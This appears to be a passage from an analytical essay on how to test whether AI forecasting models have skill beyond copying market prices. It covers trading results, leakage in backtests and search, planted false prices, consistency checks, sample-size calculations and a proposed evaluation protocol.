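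For *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi for 57 days in early 2026. They argue that profit is a harder test than accuracy because a model must be right where the crowd is wrong. All six models lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi. On Polymarket, where live trading began four weeks later, they lost only 1.1% on average.

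The same models traded on both exchanges, so much of the difference must come from the trading conditions. The researchers limited the models to 29 kinds of market on Kalshi but let them search for any market on Polymarket. The losses are good evidence that these models couldn't profit from the information they had, but weaker evidence that they had no useful information, since a trader who makes decisions every 15 to 45 minutes can lose a small advantage to costs. One model won 71% of its settled bets on Polymarket, but that doesn't show it had an advantage, because someone who only buys shares at 80 cents should win 80% of the time and just break even.

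### What start-ups report

Companies with AI forecasting systems report much better results. In July 2026, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed both companies but noted that the stock-market result could be luck.

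Luck could plausibly explain a gain of 25%. Suppose a portfolio with no skill behind it typically ends a year within 20 percentage points of the market. It would beat the market by 25 points about 11% of the time. If ten companies without skill tried, at least one would do so about two times in three, and that company would be the one to publicize its result. FutureSearch also said it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins, which makes luck less likely if it counted all its bets.

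The $2 million is harder to explain by chance. In a fair market, a gambler's expected final sum is the starting $35 whatever the strategy, so the chance of reaching $2 million is at most one in 57,000. Tens of thousands of gamblers would have to stake everything repeatedly to make one such success likely. Selection still matters, because accounts that went to zero go unreported, but on these figures the AI probably had a real advantage.

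The source of the advantage is less clear. Alexander points out that people can find mispriced markets too, but each one may take hours of work and absorb only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this on hundreds of markets a week. Its winnings could therefore come from speed and persistence in neglected markets, which would not show that it could improve a heavily traded price. The same company's bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup but had dropped to 40th partway through the summer one. When Alexander asked whether the AI could multiply its money by as much again over the next seven months, the founder said no, because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar AIs had begun competing for the rest.

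## Which evaluation designs would detect independent skill?

To detect independent skill, an evaluator has to hide the consensus, score forecasts on real outcomes, and test whether they improve on the consensus. No single design does all of this reliably, but several together come close. The main difficulty is getting enough questions. Detecting a Brier score 0.01 better than the market price's takes about 330 independent questions, and more if they depend on the same events.

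To compare the designs, suppose a market prices half of a set of questions at 60% and the other half at 40%. The true chance on each question is equally likely to be 10 percentage points above or below the price. A skilled forecaster knows the true chance. A copier submits the price it sees, or 50% if it sees none. The table gives their expected Brier scores (lower is better).

| Design | Copier | Skilled forecaster |
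|---|---|---|
| Live questions, price visible | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| The same questions, price hidden | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| False price, 20 points too high or too low | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Forecasts sealed before a market opens | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Questions with no public forecast | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Only questions where forecast and price differ by 10 points or more | No score | 0.23 (price: 0.24) |
| Search with market prices filtered out | 0.25, or 0.24 if the filter fails | 0.23 |

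### Live questions scored on outcomes

If the evaluator asks about events that haven't happened yet, records the forecasts, and scores them once the outcomes are known, no model can have learned the outcomes in training. But a model that copies the market price still matches the market and beats every weaker forecaster, so the evaluator should publish the market price's score next to each forecaster's.

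The market price used as a benchmark has to come from the same moment as the forecast, because a forecaster that copied a newer price would usually beat an older one.

Entrants also have to submit their forecasts before they can see how they are doing. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a World Cup contest in a university mathematics department. MacKay was leading with a few games left and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the runner-up had been submitting all along. The contest used a proper scoring rule, but MacKay beat this copier by only 0.002.

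### Leakage in backtests

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so many developers test on past questions instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al.) describes several ways the outcome can leak into such a test.

A model tested on past events may remember their outcomes, and the published cutoff date for its training data is only a rough guide to which ones. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt said the model's cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a lucky guess, since the press had already discussed a November visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing only on events that happen at least a few months after the cutoff, or only on events after the model's release.

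A question's inclusion in a test can also reveal its answer. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. A model that knows the test date can work this out. In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using only questions that would have resolved by the test date whatever the answer.

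Search is probably the largest source of leakage. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. The leaks had four main causes:

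- Site owners update old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Sidebars show new headlines next to old articles.
- Some pages carry the wrong date.
- A page can leak by omission. A timeline of US–Iran conflict that ran to 2025 mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then forecast 93 questions from 2025, each with at least one page that fully revealed the answer. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with strongly leaking ones. That gap overstates the effect in an ordinary backtest, where the model sees leaking and clean pages mixed together. Still, leaks that strong on one question in eight would improve a model's overall score by as much as the superforecasters' lead over the market.

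Search results can also leak later information when every page is old, because later events can affect how the search engine ranks those pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent or measure leakage. *Hindcast* (2026) replaces web search with a local archive of Reddit posts and a cutoff date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's explanation into separate claims and checks when each became known. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares a model's errors on questions from before and after its training cutoff, adjusts for difficulty using the crowd forecast of the time, and estimates how much leakage improved the score. This estimate is difficult because part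 of the difference in errors comes from the model legitimately knowing more about events close to its cutoff.

### The same questions with and without the consensus

An evaluator can run the system twice on the same questions, in separate sessions, changing only whether the prompt includes the market price. In ForecastBench's paired runs, the baseline models barely beat a constant forecast of 50% when the prompt left out the price.

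However, improving after seeing the price doesn't identify a copier, because a forecaster with independent skill can improve by the same amount. Suppose a third forecaster in the example can tell whether the true chance is above or below the usual level for such questions, but doesn't know the market price. Without the price, this forecaster answers 60% or 40% and scores 0.24. With the price, it can work out the true chance and scores 0.23. The copier also improves by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. Comparing both forecasters with the price, which itself scores 0.24, distinguishes them, because the third forecaster beats that score and the copier only matches it.

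Hiding the market price from the prompt does little if the model can search for it. For a model without search, hiding the price understates how well it would forecast in normal use.

This comparison may soon be harder for outsiders to make because, according to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to retire the leaderboard of forecasts made without the market price.

### A planted false consensus

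In this design, the evaluator shows the model a price that is 20 points too high in some runs and 20 points too low in others. A model that copies the price will shift its forecast by the full 40 points. The ideal forecaster in the example doesn't change its forecast at all, but most skilled forecasters should change theirs somewhat, so the size of the shift shouldn't be used as a skill score.

A better measure is whether the model gives more weight to sources that deserve it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses an index for numerical estimates:

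[ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

The index is 0 if the model ignores the planted number and 1 if it copies it. The evaluator calculates the index once for numbers presented as informative and once for irrelevant ones, then subtracts the second figure from the first. Suppose the true value is 100 and the planted numbers are 150 and 67. If the model answers 115 and 90 when the numbers seem informative, the index is 25/83, or 0.30. If it answers 105 and 97 when they are irrelevant, the index is 8/83, or 0.10. The difference of 0.20 suggests that the model gives more weight to numbers that seem informative. A model that copies every number would score 1 both times, a difference of 0. A model that could already answer correctly and ignored the numbers would score 0 both times, which also gives a difference of 0, so the evaluator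 needs the separate figures as well.

The false price has to be believable. A model with web access can find the real price, and a false price of 77% on an event widely known to be nearly certain may show the model that it is being tested. The evaluator also has to leave these runs out of the model's published score, because the model was deliberately misled.

### Forecasts sealed before a consensus exists

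An evaluator can write a new question, collect forecasts, and only then open the question to a market, crowd or survey. Entrants need a way to prove that they didn't change their answers later. On Foresight Arena, each agent publishes a code computed from its forecasts and a secret number. After the deadline, it reveals both, and anyone can recompute the code to check them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed this to stop agents from copying one another, but the design would work equally well for forecasts that have to be made before a market opens.

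When the market opens, its price gives an early indication of a forecast's quality, and the forecaster couldn't have copied it. But this helps only if the price reflects more information than the forecasters have. In the example, the skilled forecaster and someone who always says 50% are both exactly 10 points from the price, so we need outcomes to tell them apart.

Early prices are also a weak baseline. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* compared models with Manifold prices from each model's training cutoff. If nobody had bet by then, it used the starting probability set by the market's creator, which is 50% by default. Beating that number is not evidence that a model can beat a crowd. In *TimeSeek*, four of ten models beat the market when it had just opened, but none did just before it closed. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score, where lower is better, was 17% lower than the market price's at the start and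 83% higher at the end.

A new question isn't always new to the public, either. Bookmakers, pollsters or another platform may already cover the same event.

### Questions with no public forecast

On questions without a prediction market, a forecaster that copies the consensus can do no better than guess or use past frequencies. The evaluator also has no market forecast to compare against, so they have to create a baseline from past frequencies or from a private panel, such as Metaculus's professional forecasters.

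Good questions are hard to find in large numbers. ForecastBench generates many from data series, but Paleka and colleagues point out that these follow a few templates. In one count, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflict. A system could do well on such questions by extrapolating trends, which is useful but doesn't show that it can judge a one-off event.

Questions written from news stories are more varied, but Paleka and colleagues judged that more than 90% of one such dataset was too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a named block in Detroit. Evaluators can avoid this problem by writing questions before the events, but they then have to determine the answers later. In one project, an AI system that determined the answers using web search was wrong on 1% to 5% of questions.

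### Scoring only the disagreements

The evaluator can set a margin in advance, such as 10 percentage points, and score only the forecasts that differ from the market price by at least that much. A forecaster that copies the market would have no forecasts scored, and one that mostly follows it would be scored only on the exceptions, which are the forecasts a trader would pay for.

But this selects the forecaster's mistakes along with the market's. Suppose the true chance is typically 5 points from the price, and a forecaster's estimate of it is typically off by 10 points. When the forecast is 20 points from the price, the true chance is on average only 4 points from the price in the same direction. The forecaster then scores 0.024 worse than the price on those questions, although moving a fifth of the way from the price toward the forecast would improve on the price. A forecaster can therefore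 score badly on large disagreements and still have information that the price lacks. The evaluator can detect this information by estimating how far to move from the price toward the forecast, as the studies that combined models with prices did.

Counting how often a forecaster comes closer to the outcome than the market is also an unreliable test of skill. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the market says 50%, the forecaster says 90% and the true chance is 60%. The forecaster is closer to the outcome 60% of the time, but has a worse expected Brier score, 0.33 against the market's 0.25.

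A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can still lose money by betting on its largest disagreement with the market. In one example from Gu and colleagues, three outcomes have true chances of 5%, 10% and 85%. The market gives them 10%, 89% and 1%, and the forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%. The forecaster is less wrong overall, but the widest gap is on the first outcome, where the forecaster is much further off than the market. Gu and colleagues proved that betting on every outcome in proportion to the gap is profitable on average for any forecaster with a better Brier score than the market price, if the market is liquid enough. An evaluator could weight disagreements in the same way and would need no cutoff.

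The mix of questions matters too. In TimeSeek, 303 of Claude's 750 forecasts were more than 20 points from the market price. Claude did well against markets priced near 50% and badly against those priced near 0% or 100%, so the overall result depended largely on how many of each were in the set. The 303 forecasts came from at most 150 markets, since each market appeared at five dates.

### Filtered search and audited logs

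Turning search off would stop a model from looking up prices, but it would also make its forecasts much worse. In the live test of *AIA Forecaster*, the Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Evaluators who want to test a realistic system have to let it search and remove the consensus forecast from the results.

To test for independent skill, an evaluator has to block prediction markets, bookmakers and polling sites, remove passages on other pages that quote them, and save every query and result. The evaluator also has to control the tools the models use. Murphy sent all searches through the study's own software and left the models' built-in search off.

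An automated judge can then read the logs, but people have to check its work. AIA Forecaster compared a judge that looked for information from after the forecast date with a human reading of 502 search records. The judge caught 16 of the 25 records that contained a leak and wrongly flagged 65 others. A judge that looked for market prices could make similar mistakes, so the evaluator should read a random sample of the records it passes as well as those it flags.

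Filtering also removes legitimate evidence. Polls, for example, are among the best evidence about an election, and a forecaster that can't see them will do worse than in normal use. The logs record which pages a model read but not which ones it relied on. To test whether it relied on a suspicious page, the evaluator can delete that page and run the forecast again.

### Consistency checks

Consistency checks test whether a forecaster's answers to related questions fit together, and they need neither outcomes nor a consensus. Paleka and colleagues used ten kinds of check in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. For example, the chances of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A should equal the chance of both A and B.

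They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's probabilities. For an event and its opposite, with probabilities p and r, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

The score is zero when p and r add up to 1. If p is 50% and r is 60%, the score is about 0.01, which the researchers counted as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 58% of the questions taken from forecasting platforms.

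The link between consistency and accuracy varies widely. On the platform questions, violations of one conditional-probability check correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score. On questions written from news stories, violations of the event-and-opposite check correlated at −0.36, so the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. Some of the positive correlations arise because more capable models do better at most tasks. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions.

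A consistent forecaster can still be wrong. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecaster who gives it 90% and its opposite 10% still passes the check that the two probabilities sum to 100%. Always answering 50% passes several of the consistency checks, and copying coherent market prices would pass them all. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusts a model's forecasts to make them consistent. It improved results on the checks it adjusted for, but not accuracy. Passing these checks is weak evidence of skill, although a failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong.

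### How many questions are enough?

Whether an evaluation can detect independent skill depends on the edge, meaning how much lower the forecaster's Brier score is than the market's, and on the spread, meaning how much that difference varies from question to question. The superforecasters' results on ForecastBench give a realistic spread. Their edge was 0.0173 on 57 questions (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354). The interval is 0.0338 wide, or about 3.92 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.0086. Multiplying by √57 gives a spread of about 0.065.

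For an 80% chance of detecting a true edge at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent questions is

((1.96 + 0.84) × spread / edge)²

The table also shows a spread of 0.13, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's figure of 350 forecasts for an edge of 0.02 implies.

| True edge | Questions needed, spread 0.065 | Questions needed, spread 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 80 | 350 |
| 0.01 | 330 | 1,400 |
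| 0.005 | 1,300 | 5,600 |

MacKay's article helps to explain the difference. The spread can't be much larger than the typical gap between the two sets of probabilities. Luck matters less when many events are nearly certain, as on ForecastBench, so the spread is smaller there. In the example at the start of this section, the gap is always 10 points and every event is uncertain, so the spread is about 0.1 and detecting the edge of 0.01 takes about 720 questions.

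By the same formula, an 80% chance of detecting an edge as large as the superforecasters' would require about 110 questions. With 57 questions, the chance was about 50%.

An evaluation needs more questions when their results are correlated. If questions come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 330 questions to about 920. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole families of questions when it calculates confidence intervals, so that a translation or repeat of a question doesn't count as new evidence.

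A single event can dominate a whole test. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that is asked in September 2024 to forecast US policy for 2025. It could assume that one candidate will win and answer everything else accordingly, and half the time it would score very well. They recommend several test periods with different starting dates, so that the same election doesn't decide all of them.

Testing many systems at once creates false winners. If 20 independent entries have no edge, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly better than the market. A stricter threshold solves this, and the number of questions it requires grows slowly with the number of entries. Detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 630 questions with 20 entries and about 950 with the 527 that Dominus tested. Alternatively, the evaluator can pick the best entry on one set of questions and test only that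 entry on 330 new ones.

### Questions that resolve decades from now

No design can show skill on a question about 2050 before 2050, but evaluators can collect partial evidence by sealing the forecasts and checking their consistency now. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies similar tests to forecasts of stock returns several years ahead.

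Evaluators can also ask about milestones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that some technology will pass a test by 2028, and puts the chance of widespread use by 2050 at 60% if it passes and 20% if it doesn't. The forecast for 2050 should then be 32% today. In 2028 evaluators can score the milestone forecast and check whether the forecaster moves to 60% or 20%, depending on the result. This tests the early steps of the reasoning but not the later ones.

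Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's forecast, can encourage effort before the outcomes are known. Written reasoning may also help evaluators judge skill. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) combines 60 scores of a forecaster's explanation into one measure of quality and checks it against accuracy on resolved questions. Language models can write a polished argument for almost any forecast, so evaluators would have to repeat that check on models.

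A good record on short-term questions is the most obvious evidence of independent skill, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a forecaster with such a record would also do well on vaguer questions about the distant future.

### A combined protocol

The following protocol is designed to detect an edge of 0.01 over the market. It assumes questions come in groups of three with a within-group correlation of 0.25, so 500 questions provide about as much information as 330 independent ones.

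1. Write or collect 500 questions that have a market or crowd forecast and 200 that don't, all resolving within six months. Publish the rules for settling them, the statistical tests and a limit of one entry per team.
2. Collect sealed forecasts with the price hidden, market sources filtered out of search, and every search logged. If some of the 500 questions are new, open them to the crowd only after this step.
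3. Show each system the current price and collect a second sealed forecast. Record the price at the same moment.
4. On 100 of the questions, run each system again with a price that is too high and with one that is too low. Keep these runs out of the score.
5. Run consistency checks and audit the logs while waiting for outcomes.
6. Score the hidden-price forecasts against past frequencies and the second forecasts against the price. Use the incremental log-likelihood to measure what the hidden-price forecasts add to the price, and give the results for disagreements of 10 points or more separately. Resample whole groups of related questions for the intervals.
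7. Test the best system again on new questions before announcing that it beats the market.

A system that only copies the market price would do no better than forecasts based on past frequencies when the price is hidden, and it would add no information to the price when it is visible. A system that passes only the hidden-price test is still useful for questions without a market.

With five runs per question in each condition, a system makes 7,000 forecasts, which would cost $7,000 at an assumed $1 each. Most of the cost would be human labor. Writing and settling the questions at half an hour each, and auditing 300 logs at ten minutes each, would take about 400 hours in total for all the systems tested.

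Collecting enough market questions is harder. At the size of ForecastBench's 2026 rounds, an evaluator would need several rounds or several platforms to reach 500, and detecting an edge of 0.005 would take 2,000.
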